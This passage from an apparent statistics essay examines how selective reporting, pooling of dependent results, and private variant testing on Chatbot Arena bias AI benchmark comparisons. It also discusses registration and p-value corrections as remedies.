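The same problem arises between organisations. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which a changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes from the public leaderboard. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, this version uses Epoch AI's method with additional internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. An analyst could convert one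 scale to the other, but the two indexes probably share many public scores.

In the extreme case, pooling two identical estimates as if they were independent narrows the interval by 29%, and a nominal 95% interval then contains the true gap only 83% of the time. A joint analysis has already combined its data, so the analyst should use the interval from that analysis for the gap. New results should either go into a new joint analysis or provide a separate estimate from data the first analysis did not use.

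### Results that nobody published

The combining theorem requires each study's p-value to be valid over all repetitions, including those with disappointing results. Suppose two laboratories test models that are equally good, and each publishes only if its one-sided p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's method combines two p-values of 0.05 into 0.017, so any two published results would combine to less than that and appear to show a difference that does not exist.

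A reader who knows the publication rule can correct for it. With no true difference, a p-value that had to be below 0.05 to be published is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so dividing it by 0.05 restores a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Published p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.2 and 0.4. Fisher's method combines the corrected values into 0.28, compared with 0.002 for the uncorrected ones.

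An analyst can correct a whole p-value function in the same way:

$$p^{+}_{\text{corrected}}(\theta) = \frac{P_\theta(\text{estimate at least as high as observed})}{P_\theta(\text{estimate high enough to publish})}.$$

A lead of 2 points with a standard error of 1 has an ordinary 95% interval of 0.04 to 3.96. If the laboratory would have published only a lead above 1.645, the corrected interval is −8.5 to 3.7. A published lead just above that threshold is weak evidence, because any published lead would have had to exceed it.

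Selection also biases ability scales. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks of equal slope and publishes the five on which its model does best relative to its true ability. If chance and subject differences have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the ability estimate will be 0.74 units too high on average. An analyst who treats the five scores as a random sample would calculate a standard error of only 0.45 units.

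Lin and Lin's test on withheld benchmarks can't rule this out, because developers chose to publish the withheld scores too. Lin and Lin acknowledge that unreported results may follow a different pattern.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering scores. To reduce this bias, it runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome. However, when a model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest in the original paper, which was also a form of selection.

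Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of selective reporting or of training aimed at particular benchmarks. They compared abilities estimated from nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicized with abilities estimated from ten that those developers had not. The publicized benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate. The researchers then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance produced such a gap. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. Because there were so few benchmarks, this permutation test's nonsignificant result is weak evidence that developers report scores fairly.

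### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In its statistical model, model X beats model Y with probability $\sigma(\beta_X - \beta_Y)$, where each $\beta$ is a model's ability. This is Ho and colleagues' equation with a slope of 1 and the opponent's ability in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

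Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the paper counts 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

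Choosing the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward, even if the variants are equally good. With 27 equal variants and independent errors, the best score is on average two standard errors too high. To demonstrate the effect, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the importance of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score still benefits from the noise.

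The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of variance, and estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

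Much of the disagreement comes from different standard errors. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is about 2.25 standard errors too high, so LMArena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. The identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points, which would make the highest of 50 scores about 25 points too high.

An unsigned technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation conflates lucky variants with better ones, and that helping developers find the best model is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is fair if people then get the variant that earned the score. In April 2025, however, the Arena team said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The score was therefore for a different treatment from the model Meta had released for download.

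LMArena denies favouring large developers. It says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. It also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the paper's point that a developer can still see all the scores before choosing which variant to release, even though the rule prevents it from advertising the score of an unreleased one.

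### Registration and corrections for selection

Suppose a developer compares 27 variants with a rival in independent tests, and all of them are exactly as good as the rival. The chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{27} = 0.75.$$

The smallest p-value is below about 0.025 half the time. Pooling makes the error worse. If two developers each report their smallest p-value and a reader combines the two with Fisher's method, the combined p-value is below 0.05 more than 98% of the time.

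Registration would prevent this. The developer would publish a list of the variants, benchmarks, settings and planned analysis before any testing, and would then publish every result. A reader could combine all the results, or choose a subset by a rule that ignores the scores, and the usual theory would apply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* similarly recommends banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. A limit alone is not enough, because the best of three equal variants still has a 14% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

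If the developer reports only the best result but discloses the number of tests, the reader can correct the p-value. For 27 independent tests, the corrected value is $1-(1-p)^{27}$, which turns 0.01 into 0.24. The original p-value must be below 0.0019 for the corrected value to be significant at the 5% level. If the tests may be dependent, multiplying the p-value by 27 is safe. The reader can then combine the corrected p-value with independent results from other laboratories.

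This corrects the test of no difference but not the estimated lead, which is still too high. The simplest way to fix the estimate is to test the chosen variant again on new data and ignore the data used to choose it. LMArena planned to do part of this. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A score based only on those votes would have no selection bias, but if the score also includes 3,000 votes from the testing period, an 11-point bias falls only to about 7 points.

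When the number of tests is undisclosed, a reader can still calculate how many would make the result nonsignificant. If the p-value is multiplied by the number of tests, a p-value of 0.001 remains significant at the 0.05 level for up to 50 tests, while one of 0.02 remains significant for only two.

Neither registration nor a correction removes contamination or fixes a faulty harness. Some independent testing programmes do address contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced one that uses datasets hidden from developers. Hidden questions make it harder to train on the answers, but selective reporting remains possible unless the testing organisation publishes every result.
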